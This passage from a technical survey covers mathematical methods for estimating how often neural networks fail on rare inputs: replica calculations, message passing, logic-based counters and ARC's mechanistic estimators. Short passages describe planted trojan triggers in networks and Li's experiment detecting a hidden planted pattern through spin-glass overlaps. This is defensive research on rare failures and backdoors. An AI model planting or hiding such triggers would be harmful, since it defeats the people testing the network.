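To study the low outputs, Winer and Hanin tilt the input distribution by multiplying the probability of each input by exp(−βH(x)), where β controls the strength of the tilt. At β = 0, the distribution is unchanged. As β rises, inputs with lower outputs become more likely, just as low-energy states become more likely when a physical system cools. The partition function Z is the average of exp(−βH(x)) over the original distribution.

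We can get a failure probability from Z with a simple inequality. Every input with an output of −eN or lower contributes at least exp(βeN) to the average. Therefore

Pr[H ≤ −eN] ≤ Z · exp(−βeN)

for every positive β. The value of β that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the best bound, and in well-behaved cases this bound has the correct exponent when N is large. Winer and Hanin write the resulting tail law as

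P(E) ~ exp(N·s(E/N)),

where E is the output and s is a function that depends on the architecture. The aim of the calculation is to find s.

### Why the average over networks gives the wrong tail

Winer and Hanin begin with a network that has no hidden layers, so that its output is just H = h₁x₁ + … + h_N x_N with random weights h. Here one can calculate both kinds of average exactly:

- The typical log Z is Nβ²/2.
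- The log of the average Z is −(N/2) ln(1 − β²).

These two quantities are close when β is small, but at β = 1 the second is infinite. Networks with unusually large weights are exponentially rare, but their Z is so large that they dominate the average.

Suppose N is 1,000 and a failure is an output of −500 or lower. The typical log Z gives a failure probability of e⁻¹²⁵, while the average Z gives e⁻¹¹³, about 160,000 times higher. As in the half-space problem, the exact average is far too high for nearly every network. Without hidden layers, one can calculate the typical log Z directly, and Winer and Hanin use this case only to illustrate the replica method.

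### Following the overlaps through the layers

With hidden layers, the calculation is hard to do directly because the output depends on the input through thousands of random weights. The replica method makes it manageable by considering several inputs to the same network at once, each drawn from the tilted distribution.

Winer and Hanin define the overlap of two inputs at a given layer by multiplying each neuron's outputs on the two inputs and averaging the products over the layer. The overlaps of all pairs of inputs form a small table. Given the table for one layer, the weighted sums in the next layer are normally distributed, and their covariances are exactly the table's entries. The thousands of weights therefore affect the result only through these tables, one per layer.

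The final output is also normal given the last table, so exp(−βH) is easy to average over the last layer's weights. The remaining steps are to find the tables that dominate the average when N is large, and then to reduce the number of inputs to zero, as the replica method requires.

Winer and Hanin do this numerically with what they call the zipper method:

1. Start with a guess for the overlaps and for a second set of numbers, which measure how strongly the preference for low outputs acts on each layer.
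2. Go forwards from the input, updating each layer's overlaps.
3. Go backwards from the output, updating the second set of numbers.
4. Repeat until the values settle, usually after four or five rounds.

The method provably works when β is small, and in practice it also seems to converge when β is large. But if the starting tables are replica symmetric, they stay symmetric, even when another solution would be better. To test for symmetry breaking, Winer and Hanin start with tables that break the symmetry slightly and check whether the asymmetry grows.

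Deep linear networks, whose neurons pass on their weighted sums unchanged, have an exact solution. In this solution, if all the layers have the same width and β is 0.5, two inputs from the tilted distribution have a cosine of 0.2. The cosine rises to 0.33 after the first hidden layer and 0.56 after the fourth. So inputs that look rather different can produce similar activity deeper in the network when both lead to the same rare output. Winer and Hanin confirmed the solution with a separate calculation that doesn't use replicas.

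### How the activation function matters

A neuron's activation function turns its weighted sum into its output. Winer and Hanin found that some activation functions lead to replica symmetry breaking (RSB) and others apparently do not. In the table below, ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The "nearly linear" functions are a linear function plus a small cubic term, which is smaller in deeper networks.

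| Network | Inputs with very low outputs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, sine | Replica symmetric up to β of about 4.5, then apparently full RSB | Numerical solution |
| Shallow, tanh | Replica symmetric at every β tried | Numerical solution |
| Shallow, ReLU | Replica symmetric at every β tried | Numerical solution |
| Deep, linear | Replica symmetric | Exact solution |
| Deep, nearly linear | Apparently replica symmetric | Numerical solution in the limit of great depth |

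In the sine network at large β, the tilted distribution concentrates on a few separate clusters of inputs, each around a different low point of the output. For full RSB, Winer and Hanin used a table with 50 levels of nesting and found that the overlaps took a continuous range of values. This is strong numerical evidence but not a proof.

The difference probably arises because sine goes up and down repeatedly. A sine neuron gives the same output for many different weighted sums, so the total output can be made low in many incompatible ways. With tanh or ReLU, raising a neuron's weighted sum never lowers its output, so each neuron favours one side of its boundary, as in the half-space problem.

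A network can be replica symmetric and still have many local minima, which are points where every small change to the input raises the output. Tanh networks seem to be like this. But one region holds nearly all of the tilted distribution, so the minima outside it have no effect on the count. They could still matter to a tester who searches for failures by adjusting an input step by step, since the search might stop at a local minimum that is not low enough to be a failure.

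RSB also seems irrelevant to the failure probabilities that matter in practice, at least in these networks. In a sine network with 1,000 hidden neurons, an output with a probability of about one in a billion corresponds to a β of roughly 0.3, far below 4.5. At that β, the output's distribution is still close to normal, so we could estimate the tail from its variance alone. We need the full replica calculation only for much rarer outputs.

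### Checking the theory by simulation

Winer and Hanin tested their replica calculation on 50 random tanh networks of width 200, with various numbers of layers. They sampled inputs from the tilted distribution and measured the average output at each β. The results agreed closely with the calculation.

The average output is minus the slope of log Z as β changes, so a correct curve for the output also gives a correct log Z, but small errors in the curve add up. In a linear network of width 200, log Z is 100 at β = 1, so a 1% error throughout the curve would make Z wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

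This test covers only cases where a computer can sample inputs from the tilted distribution efficiently. Winer and Hanin expect this to be possible when the low-output inputs form one connected region. They report no similar test for the sine network at large β, so the replica result for that case rests on the equations alone. There the inputs split into separate clouds, and a simulation could easily get stuck in one of them.

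### What the tail law leaves out

The tail law gives only the leading exponent for very wide networks. We can check the resulting error in the network without hidden layers, where we know the exact probability. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and a failure is an output of −200 or lower. The tail law gives a failure probability of e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹. The exact probability for a network with typical weights is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the tail law is too high by a factor of 16. That would be tolerable for many safety purposes, but nobody has worked out how large the error is for deeper networks. Winer and Hanin see no obstacle in principle to calculating corrections for finite width, but they have not done so.

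The law also describes a family of networks rather than any one of them. In the same example, the sum of the squared weights varies by about 4.5% from network to network, which changes the failure probability by a factor of about 2.4. If the limit is −500 instead of −200, the factor is a few hundred. For a linear network, we could add up the squared weights and calculate the failure probability exactly, but the replica calculation cannot use the weights of a particular deep network.

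The most serious limitation is that the weights are random. Winer and Hanin give a heuristic argument that a small amount of training would not change their results. They estimate that only an exponentially small fraction of random networks have a different exponent, so training would have to move the weights into that set for the theory to fail.

However, training easily reaches exponentially small sets of weight settings. For any network with yes/no outputs, the share of weight settings that fit m random labels is 2⁻ᵐ on average. A network of width 200 that has learned a few hundred random labels therefore belongs to a set as small as the exceptional one might be. Its tail may still match that of a random network, but the argument no longer guarantees this.

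Winer and Hanin point out another possible conflict with trained networks. Their calculation relies on Parisi's tables of overlaps, which imply that among any three typical inputs the two largest distances are equal. Language models often arrange concepts in parallelograms, so that the step from "woman" to "man" is about the same as the step from "queen" to "king". A parallelogram cannot satisfy Parisi's rule. In a square with sides of length 1, for example, the distances between any three corners are 1, 1 and 1.41, so the two largest differ. Winer and Hanin found no sign of parallelograms in random networks, but a theory of trained ones might need a different kind of table.

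## Has message passing been run on trained networks?

Researchers have applied message passing to networks trained to recognise real images, but they used it to find good weights or describe them, not to estimate how often a network fails.

### From sparse graphs to full layers

Each constraint in the logical puzzles involves only a few variables, but each neuron in an ordinary network layer takes every input. With 1,000 inputs of +1 or −1, a belief propagation (BP) message from a neuron to an input is a sum over 2⁹⁹⁹ settings of the other inputs.

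Two approximations make the calculation manageable. If every weight is small and the inputs are nearly independent, a neuron's weighted sum is close to normal, so we need only its mean and variance. Since no single neuron affects an input much, an input's messages to different neurons are nearly the same, and we can replace them with one mean and one variance per input, plus a small correction. The result is approximate message passing (AMP), which Lauditi and colleagues present as the form BP takes in problems with many weak interactions. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons, AMP replaces 200,000 BP messages with a few numbers for each input and each neuron.

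Consider the layer from the previous section, which fails when all k neurons are on. Let wₐᵢ be the weight from input i to neuron a, and let mᵢ and vᵢ be the estimated mean and variance of input i among the failing inputs. Each round of AMP has four steps:

1. Estimate the mean and variance of each neuron's weighted sum: Vₐ = Σᵢ wₐᵢ² vᵢ and ωₐ = Σᵢ wₐᵢ mᵢ − Vₐgₐ, using gₐ from the previous round (zero at the start).
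2. Calculate Pₐ, the probability that a normal variable with mean ωₐ and variance Vₐ is at least zero. Then gₐ is the slope of log Pₐ as ωₐ changes, and Γₐ is minus the slope of gₐ.
3. Add up the neurons' effects on each input: Aᵢ = Σₐ wₐᵢ² Γₐ and Bᵢ = Σₐ wₐᵢ gₐ + Aᵢmᵢ.
4. Multiply the input's original distribution by exp(Bᵢx − Aᵢx²/2), and take the new mean and variance. For inputs of ±1 with equal probability, mᵢ = tanh(Bᵢ) and vᵢ = 1 − mᵢ².

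The term −Vₐgₐ in step 1, called the Onsager correction, serves the same purpose as leaving out the returning message in ordinary BP. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons, and each neuron's squared weights add up to 1. In the first round, every ωₐ is 0 and every gₐ is 0.80, so each neuron shifts all the inputs slightly towards its own weights. When the neuron adds up its inputs in the second round, this shift raises the total by about 0.75.

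This echo contains no information about what the other 99 neurons require. Without the correction, AMP would estimate the neuron's chance of being on, given the others, at about 78%. The correct figure is near 50%, shifted a little by the other neurons. The estimate of Z contains one such factor per neuron, so over 100 neurons the product of these factors alone would be wrong by a factor of about 10¹⁹.

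Once the numbers settle, the Bethe formula becomes

log Z ≈ Σₐ (log Pₐ + Vₐgₐ²/2) + Σᵢ (log Zᵢ − Bᵢmᵢ + Aᵢ(vᵢ + mᵢ²)/2),

where Zᵢ is the average of exp(Bᵢx − Aᵢx²/2) over the input's original distribution. Here Z is the failure probability. For a single neuron with many inputs, the formula gives 1/2, as it should. When there are few neurons per input, its leading correction for the particular weights is (L² − k)/π, the same as in the previous section's formula.

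AMP has an older relative in the physics of magnets. David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer published equations in 1977, now called the TAP equations, for the average direction mᵢ of each spin in a magnet with known couplings Jᵢⱼ:

artanh(mᵢ) = β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ − β²mᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ²(1 − mⱼ²).

Here β is one over the temperature. The first term is the pull of the other spins, and the second is again the Onsager correction, which accounts for the feedback from spin i to itself. Spin i shifts spin j by about βJᵢⱼ(1 − mⱼ²)mᵢ, and that shift acts back on spin i through the same coupling. Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, point out that the equations apply to a single system, so they still make sense when training has set the couplings and there is no random family to average over.

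### Several layers

In a deep network, the messages travel forwards and then backwards. *Deep learning via message passing algorithms based on belief propagation* (Lucibello, Pittorino and colleagues, 2021) gives the equations for training, where the inputs are known and the weights are unknown. To count failures, we would treat the weights as known and the inputs as unknown, which makes the equations simpler because known weights have no variance.

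The forward pass computes the mean and variance of each neuron's weighted sum from the previous layer, as in step 1, and then those of the neuron's output. The backward pass starts from the failure condition and computes how strongly each neuron's output affects the chance of failure. The algorithm combines the two at every neuron and uses the updated estimates in the next round. For example, if the forward pass gives a neuron a 10% chance of being on, and the backward pass makes failure nine times as likely when it is on, the neuron is on for half of the failing inputs.

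If we remove the failure condition, all the backward messages are zero and the estimate is Z = 1. This is correct, since the probabilities of all inputs add up to 1, and it makes a useful test for programming errors.

### What AMP assumes about the weights

The standard theory of AMP assumes the weights are independent and random, with mean 0 and variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. According to Lucibello and colleagues, multi-layer message passing gives exact probabilities only under statistical assumptions about untrained weights. They also report clear evidence that correlations in deep networks do not decay as BP requires, which makes BP's convergence and accuracy unpredictable.

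AMP can underestimate a probability when neurons have identical weights. Suppose training gives 20 neurons in a layer exactly the same weights, so they always switch on together, like the twenty features in the first section. The probability that all 20 are on is 1/2. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives about one in a million. The AMP formula gives about 0.09, which is much closer but still too low by a factor of nearly six. Every weight is still small, so only the independence assumption has failed. The Onsager correction removes the effect of a neuron's own influence returning to it, but not the identical contributions from its 19 copies, which AMP treats as separate evidence. The messages also oscillate in this example unless each update keeps more than about half of the old value.

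Training creates shared structure among the neurons in real networks, though they are rarely exact copies of each other. Barney and colleagues put all of a network's weights into one large symmetric matrix and calculated its eigenvalues. Before training, the eigenvalues formed a single continuous mass. Training barely moved most of them but separated a few from the rest. Each of these few corresponds to a pattern that many neurons share.

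Some versions of AMP need weaker assumptions. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (Gabrié, 2019) reviews algorithms for weight matrices whose entries are not independent. One of them, vector AMP, allows the matrix to stretch some directions much more than others. Its theory still requires those directions to be random, but in a trained network they depend on what the network has learned.

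### Training networks with messages

Lucibello and colleagues showed that message passing can train deep networks about as well as the usual gradient methods. Most of their networks had weights and neuron outputs of ±1. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution for every weight. It takes a small batch of labelled images, treats each correct label as a constraint, and passes messages forwards and backwards once. The updated distributions become the starting point for the next batch, and the process repeats until nearly all the probability lies on one set of weights.

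For networks with two hidden layers of 501 neurons, the test errors were close to those of BinaryNet, a gradient method for binary networks:

| Images | Error with BP | Error with AMP | Error with BinaryNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 11.8% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 58.7% | 58.5% | 59.0% |

BP did better than BinaryNet on networks with up to 90% of the weights removed, while AMP did worse. This is expected, because AMP relies on each neuron having many inputs.

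We can't learn much about counting from these results, because an algorithm can find good weights even if its probabilities are inaccurate. Lucibello and colleagues found that averaging predictions over the estimated distribution of weights gave lower test errors than using a single set of weights, so the probabilities contain some useful information. But the Bethe formula requires messages that have converged, and the training algorithm stops after one round per batch. A more exact version that used all the images at once had difficulty converging.

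When the weights are unknown, the neurons in a hidden layer are interchangeable, and BP tends towards a useless solution in which they are all the same. Lucibello and colleagues had to give the weights slightly different starting distributions to prevent this. The problem would not arise in a failure count, because the weights of a trained network already distinguish its neurons.

For future work, they suggest using the messages to calculate a local entropy. That would measure how many settings of the weights near a solution also work, not how many inputs cause a failure.

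### Trained networks as magnets

Barney and colleagues modeled each neuron as a spin and each weight as a coupling, then used the TAP equations to track how the resulting spin system changed during training. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons to recognize handwritten digits. The error rate was 1.9% for networks with ReLU neurons and 2.7% for networks with neurons that output ±1.

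At high temperature, the only solution of the TAP equations is mᵢ = 0 for every spin. Barney and colleagues looked for the temperature at which other solutions first appear as the magnet cools. Near that point the mᵢ are small, so the equations become linear and the problem reduces to finding eigenvalues.

Before training, the magnet is a layered version of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass. Barney and colleagues showed that replica symmetry breaks at the glass transition, where a huge number of solutions appear together. If the layers are equally wide and the weights have variance C divided by the width, the transition temperature of a very deep network is √(2C). Early in training, the glass transition disappeared. Instead, a single solution and its mirror image appeared first, at a temperature that rose as training continued. The rise slowed around when the error rate levelled off.

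This is only tentative support for BP, which works best when there are few competing solutions. The calculation applies only near the transition temperature, and more solutions could appear when the magnet is colder. The magnet also differs from the network. Its couplings act in both directions, so later layers influence earlier ones, and its partition function includes patterns of activity that no input could produce.

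Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, built the same kind of magnet but studied it with random sampling instead of message passing. For a block of three layers with 256 neurons each, Li drew 1,000 spin configurations at each temperature and measured their average overlap, ignoring its sign. Below a temperature of about 2.5, trained networks had clearly higher overlaps than random ones. In one simple task, the overlap began to rise only after the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, so it measures something that they don't.

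Li also tested whether the overlap could reveal a hidden weakness. Before normal training, Li trained a block to give a fixed response to one random pattern, then rescaled its weights so that their distribution looked like an ordinary random start. The block's overlap curve still differed from that of an ordinary random start. Li then trained the block on its real task at two different learning rates, which gave similar losses and accuracies. The network trained at the lower rate remained vulnerable to the planted pattern, and its overlap curve differed from that of the network trained at the higher rate.

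This result is interesting for safety, but the test was narrow. When Li planted a pattern in the input images instead of inside the network, the overlap curve did not change in the same way. An unusual curve also doesn't show which inputs cause a failure or how common those inputs are.

Lucibello and colleagues estimate probabilities of weights, Barney and colleagues calculate a transition temperature, and Li measures the similarity of spin configurations, but none of these quantities is a failure probability.

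### Counting failures in binarized networks

The closest work on trained networks counts bad inputs with logic solvers instead of message passing. NPAQ, a tool by Baluta and colleagues, converts a binarized network and a failure condition into a logical formula and counts the solutions with ApproxMC3. The conversion adds variables, so NPAQ counts only distinct settings of the inputs. By default, its answer is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability.

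The NPAQ evaluation used 1,056 counting problems from 84 trained networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. NPAQ solved 97.1% of the problems within 24 hours each. Reducing the permitted error from the default 80% to 10% on three problems changed the counts by no more than about 10%, so the default estimates were probably much more accurate than guaranteed. The stricter setting took many times longer.

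One experiment measured how often small changes to an image make a network give a wrong answer. For 30 test images of handwritten digits, each reduced to 100 black or white pixels, NPAQ counted the ways of changing a few pixels that caused an error.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Test accuracy | Wrong with up to 2 pixels changed | Wrong with 5 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 22.3% |
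| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 38.7% |

The most accurate network was also the easiest to fool by changing five pixels, although NPAQ timed out on 17 of its 30 images in that test.

Another experiment involved trojans, hidden triggers that make a network give an answer chosen by an attacker. In one network, the trigger worked on 77.7% of the test images that contained it, but on only 0.19% of all possible images that contained it, most of which look like random noise. The difference is entirely due to the choice of input distribution.

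These failures are not rare by the standards of the earlier sections. Sampling can easily measure even a 0.19% failure rate, with a 10% error after about 50,000 runs. NPAQ's advantage is that its running time did not depend noticeably on the share of bad inputs, so it could in principle count much rarer failures. Network size is a more serious limit, since 27 of the 31 unsolved problems came from the largest design.

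The counter in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* is faster because it avoids translating the network into ordinary logical clauses, which can produce millions of variables for a few hundred neurons. It can also produce a certificate that a separate, formally verified program can check. It produced a count and a checked certificate for 827 of 960 problems, compared with 41 for the older method. The checking exposed a mistake in the new solver that ordinary testing could easily have missed.

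### Rare cascades

Physicists have used BP to estimate a rare-event probability in a system that resembles a neural network. *Large deviations of cascade processes on graphs* (Altarelli, Braunstein and colleagues, 2013) studies cascades such as the spread of an innovation or of financial distress. Much like a neuron, each node switches on when the weighted sum of its active neighbours reaches a threshold. It then stays on. A few nodes, the seeds, start on, and the rare event is that a random set of seeds eventually activates the whole graph.

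Running the cascade from random seeds would almost never show this. Altarelli and colleagues describe a cascade by the time at which each node switches on. Each node's time must follow from its neighbours' times, so counting cascades becomes a constraint problem. The constraints at two neighbouring nodes both involve those nodes' times, which would create short loops, so each BP variable is the pair of times for the two nodes joined by a link. An extra weight favours large cascades, as β favoured low outputs in the random networks.

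The method was tested on random graphs in which each node has three neighbours and activates once at least two of them are active. With 30 nodes, all possible seed sets (the nodes active at the start) could be listed. For graphs of 50 and 100 nodes and infinitely large graphs, the cavity method gave the share of seed sets that activate the whole graph. With too few seeds, this share shrinks exponentially as the graph grows.

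When each node had four neighbours and still needed two active ones to activate, BP stopped converging in the range where the rare cascades should occur, and damping did not help. Altarelli and colleagues suspect that long-range correlations were the cause, possibly with solutions split into clusters. A related algorithm found small sets of seeds that activated a graph of 10,000 nodes, so the rare cascades existed even though BP could not count them.

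Later work extends the approach to systems whose nodes can switch off again. In *Backtracking Dynamical Cavity Method*, Behrens, Hudcová and Zdeborová (2023) start from the possible final states and count the histories that lead to them. This resembles counting the inputs that lead to a given output, with each time step corresponding to a layer. They found that going back only a few steps accounts for a number of starting states close to the total on a logarithmic scale. *Minority Takeover in Majority Dynamics* (2025) builds on this method to search for rare starting states from which an initial minority wins, even though each node copies the majority of its neighbours.

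Such a method would need major changes to work on an ordinary network. Each message is a table over the histories of two neighbouring nodes. For five time steps, the table has 4⁵ = 1,024 entries, and each further step multiplies that by four. The computation at a node also grows quickly with its number of neighbours. The theory is exact only for very large graphs with few links per node. Behrens and colleagues mention neural networks as a possible application, but they mean training, where the starting state is a set of weights.

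### What a direct test would involve

A first test could use a small network like those of Baluta and colleagues, with 100 input pixels, one layer of 100 neurons that output ±1, and one score for each digit. Suppose a failure means that the score for "9" exceeds some limit on an image of random pixels. The test would then go as follows:

1. Train the network, fix its weights and give every pixel an independent probability of being black.
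2. Run the forward and backward passes repeatedly, with damping, until the messages stop changing.
3. Repeat from different starting messages. If they settle in different ways, record every estimate and take the largest as the main one.
4. Calculate log Z from the final messages with the Bethe formula.
5. Raise the limit on the score and repeat, so that the failure probability falls from about 10% to one in a billion or less.

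Each round of message passing takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the network. Even 1,000 rounds would take only about as much as a few thousand ordinary runs, while sampling needs a hundred billion runs to measure a probability of one in a billion to within 10%.

For common failures, sampling would give the true answer. For rarer ones, we could fix 70 of the pixels and run the network on all 2³⁰ (about a billion) settings of the other 30, which would give exact probabilities down to one in a billion. The five-pixel changes in Baluta and colleagues' experiment are even easier to check, since there are only about 75 million per image, but AMP would need an extra constraint to fix the number of changed pixels.

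The logic-based counters could provide the comparison when all 100 pixels are free. Even the approximate ones would be accurate enough to detect a tenfold error.

The test should also include a copy of the trained network with the weights shuffled within each layer. AMP assumes many inputs, and 30 may be too few, so some error would be likely even with random weights. If the estimates were accurate for the shuffled network but wrong for the trained one, the cause would be the structure that training created. Repeating the comparison at several stages of training would show when the errors begin.

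## How well do other sampling-free estimators do?

It is hard to know in advance how accurate BP and the replica method will be for a particular network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead starts with an accuracy target and tries to build estimators that work from a network's weights and are at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

### The matching sampling principle

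ARC conjectures that such an estimator exists for any computation with a random input, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In the version for random problems, a function M takes two arguments. The first, c, holds the random constants that define the problem, such as a network's weights. The second, x, is a random input. The estimator G knows c and has to estimate the average of M(c, x) over x. Its accuracy must satisfy

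E_c[(G(c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M(c, x)],

and its running time can be at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² runs of M. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with N = 1/ε² runs. G still produces a single-instance estimate, because it sees the constants of the problem in front of it. Only the grading averages over problems.

ARC also requires G to be mechanistic. The term has no formal definition, but it roughly means that G deduces its answer from the structure of M. Suppose G has a reason to estimate the average output as 0, and then runs M on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has not deduced from M's structure that the other inputs behave like those 100.

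In some problems, no method can do much better than sampling. If the output depends on only ten input bits and follows no pattern, there are 1,024 values to average. An estimator with time to check 512 of them has to guess the rest, so it does only slightly better than 512 random samples. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method that matches sampling everywhere will do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

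Satisfying the inequality does not show that an estimator is accurate for rare failures, so that accuracy needs separate evidence. If M is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, its variance is about p, so the permitted squared error is about p/N. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller than p/N whenever p is below 1/N. It would therefore pass the test for failures so rare that N samples contain fewer than one on average.

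### Multiplying in one constraint at a time

ARC's first successes were with products of random functions,

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(c_k, x),

where each factor is a constraint that equals 1 if x satisfies it and 0 if not. The layer of neurons that fails when all of them are on has this form, and so does random 3-SAT.

The exact product quickly becomes too complicated to write down. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a workaround called deduction–projection. The deduction step multiplies the next constraint into the product so far, and the projection step replaces the result with a simpler function. The estimate is the average of the function that remains after the last constraint.

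Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Let their weight vectors v₁ and v₂ have length 1, and let the inputs follow a standard bell curve. The function "neuron 1 is on" jumps from 0 to 1, and its best linear approximation is 0.5 + 0.399(v₁·x). Multiplying this by "neuron 2 is on" and averaging over x gives

1/4 + r/(2π), where r = v₁·v₂.

The exact formula, given earlier, has arcsin(r) where the estimate has r. At the typical r for 1,000 inputs, the estimate is off by about three parts in a million. Even at r = 0.5, it is only 1% too low.

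With more neurons, the projection step needs a rule for what to keep. Let g be the product so far and f the constraints still to come. The final answer depends only on the average of f × g, so the projection should keep the components of g that are likely to overlap with f. The estimator finds these using the known distribution of the remaining constraints, without using f itself. It treats functions of x as vectors and computes the eigenvectors of the average of f fᵀ. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which f tends to be largest, so the projection keeps the components of g along them. The largest discarded eigenvalue limits the error.

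For random half-spaces, the directions to keep are the low-degree polynomials. With n inputs there are about n²/2 quadratic terms and n³/6 cubic ones, so a random neuron correlates less with any particular term as the degree rises. To compete with N samples, ARC keeps terms up to the largest degree d for which nᵈ ≤ N. For 1,000 inputs and a million samples, that is degree 2.

The method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for random half-spaces and for the share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. ARC has a second algorithm for 3-SAT that needs less randomness. It works for products of simple functions whose coefficients have random signs but can be any size.

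The results for permanents are mixed. The permanent of a table of zeros and ones counts the ways to pick one entry from each row and column so that every picked entry is 1. For example, it counts the ways to give n workers one job each when each worker can do only some of the jobs. Deduction–projection does worse than sampling on these tables. If the entries are +1 or −1 instead, the problem is trivial. The n! terms of the permanent are uncorrelated and average zero, so always answering zero beats sampling with fewer than n! samples. For a 20 × 20 table, n! is about 2 × 10¹⁸.

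*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., December 2026) examines whether a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling. With N samples, sampling's squared error falls as 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so its total squared error over all budgets is infinite. A finite total would amount to a logarithmic speed-up. The paper presents estimators that achieve this for several problems, including random k-SAT. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture that this speed-up is always possible.

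None of these guarantees covers the counts in the earlier sections. In a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the average share of assignments that satisfy every clause is (7/8)⁴⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. For 100 neurons that must all be on, the average is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In both cases, an answer of zero would meet ARC's standard at any feasible compute budget. Although the theory doesn't guarantee it, the method may do much better than that, since its estimate shrinks with each constraint roughly as the true value does.

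The constraints must also be random in a symmetric way. ARC believes it can handle half-spaces whose weights share one preferred direction, but it has no general solution for weights with an arbitrary covariance or half-spaces that a learning algorithm has chosen.

### Carrying cumulants through the layers

In a deep network, the failure condition is no longer a simple product of constraints on the input. For this case, ARC uses cumulant propagation, which tracks the distribution of neuron activity from one layer to the next.

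Cumulants are summary numbers for a set of random quantities. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and three-way dependence, and higher orders measure dependence that the lower ones leave out. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so these higher-order cumulants describe how a distribution differs from a normal one.

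Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply the method to fully connected networks (also called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with n neurons in every layer. They choose a maximum order K and proceed as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. All their other cumulants are zero.
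2. Pass the cumulants through a layer's weights W. This step is exact. The means m become Wm, the covariance matrix C becomes WCWᵀ, and a third-order cumulant picks up three copies of W.
3. Pass them through the activation function. This step is approximate.
4. Repeat for each layer, and report the mean of the output.

The third step uses Hermite polynomials, which are 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. If z follows a standard bell curve, these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another. In terms of them, the ReLU function is

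ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

If two neurons' weighted sums are standard normal with correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is then

0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

In a random network of width 256, the correlation between two neurons is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06. The first two terms of the series then give the covariance to within one part in 100,000, and the terms shrink faster in wider networks.

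The series works badly when both neurons are the same. Then ρ is 1, and the covariance is the neuron's variance, 0.341. The first two terms give 0.330, which is 3% too low at any network width. Similar errors affect every cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once.

Wu and colleagues avoid this by also expanding powers of the activation function. They calculate the variance by taking the mean of the squared output directly, which is 0.5, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.159, to get exactly 0.341. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises the next order up. For K = 1, this number is the layer's total variance. Without these two changes, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

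### The theorem and the experiments

To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each, for a total of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version of cumulant propagation needs the same order of operations. A second version stores the highest-order cumulants in factorised form. For 256 neurons, there are nearly 17 million third-order cumulants, but the factorised form stores only about a constant times n² numbers. This reduces the number of operations to order n/ε², a factor of n fewer than sampling.

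The theorem assumes independent normal weights with variance 2/n, normal inputs, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. The target ε² must be at most about 1/n², which at width 256 is the accuracy of about 65,000 samples, and it cannot shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that adding orders can make the error arbitrarily small for a particular network. The error is also averaged over random weights, so it could be larger for some networks.

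ReLU isn't a polynomial, so Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks by experiment, with up to 256 neurons per layer. They compared the estimates with averages over 17 billion samples. At a width of 256, the factorised versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. The best versions for four layers beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by more than 100-fold. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4.

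They conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. If so, doubling the depth raises this bound as much as halving the width does.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often run slower than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

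### How far into the tail the estimates hold

To test rare outputs, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that returns 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They tested 205 networks, again with four hidden layers of width 256, and grouped them by how rare the event was. With K = 3, the algorithm took about as much computation as 5,695 samples, which are too few to estimate probabilities much below 1 in 5,700 well.

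At probabilities of about 2 in a million, 100 times lower than 1 in 5,700, the algorithm's relative error was still under 30%. Sampling would need more than six million runs for the same accuracy, about 1,100 times the budget. The algorithm outperformed every alternative in the comparison until the probability fell to about 2 in 100 million.

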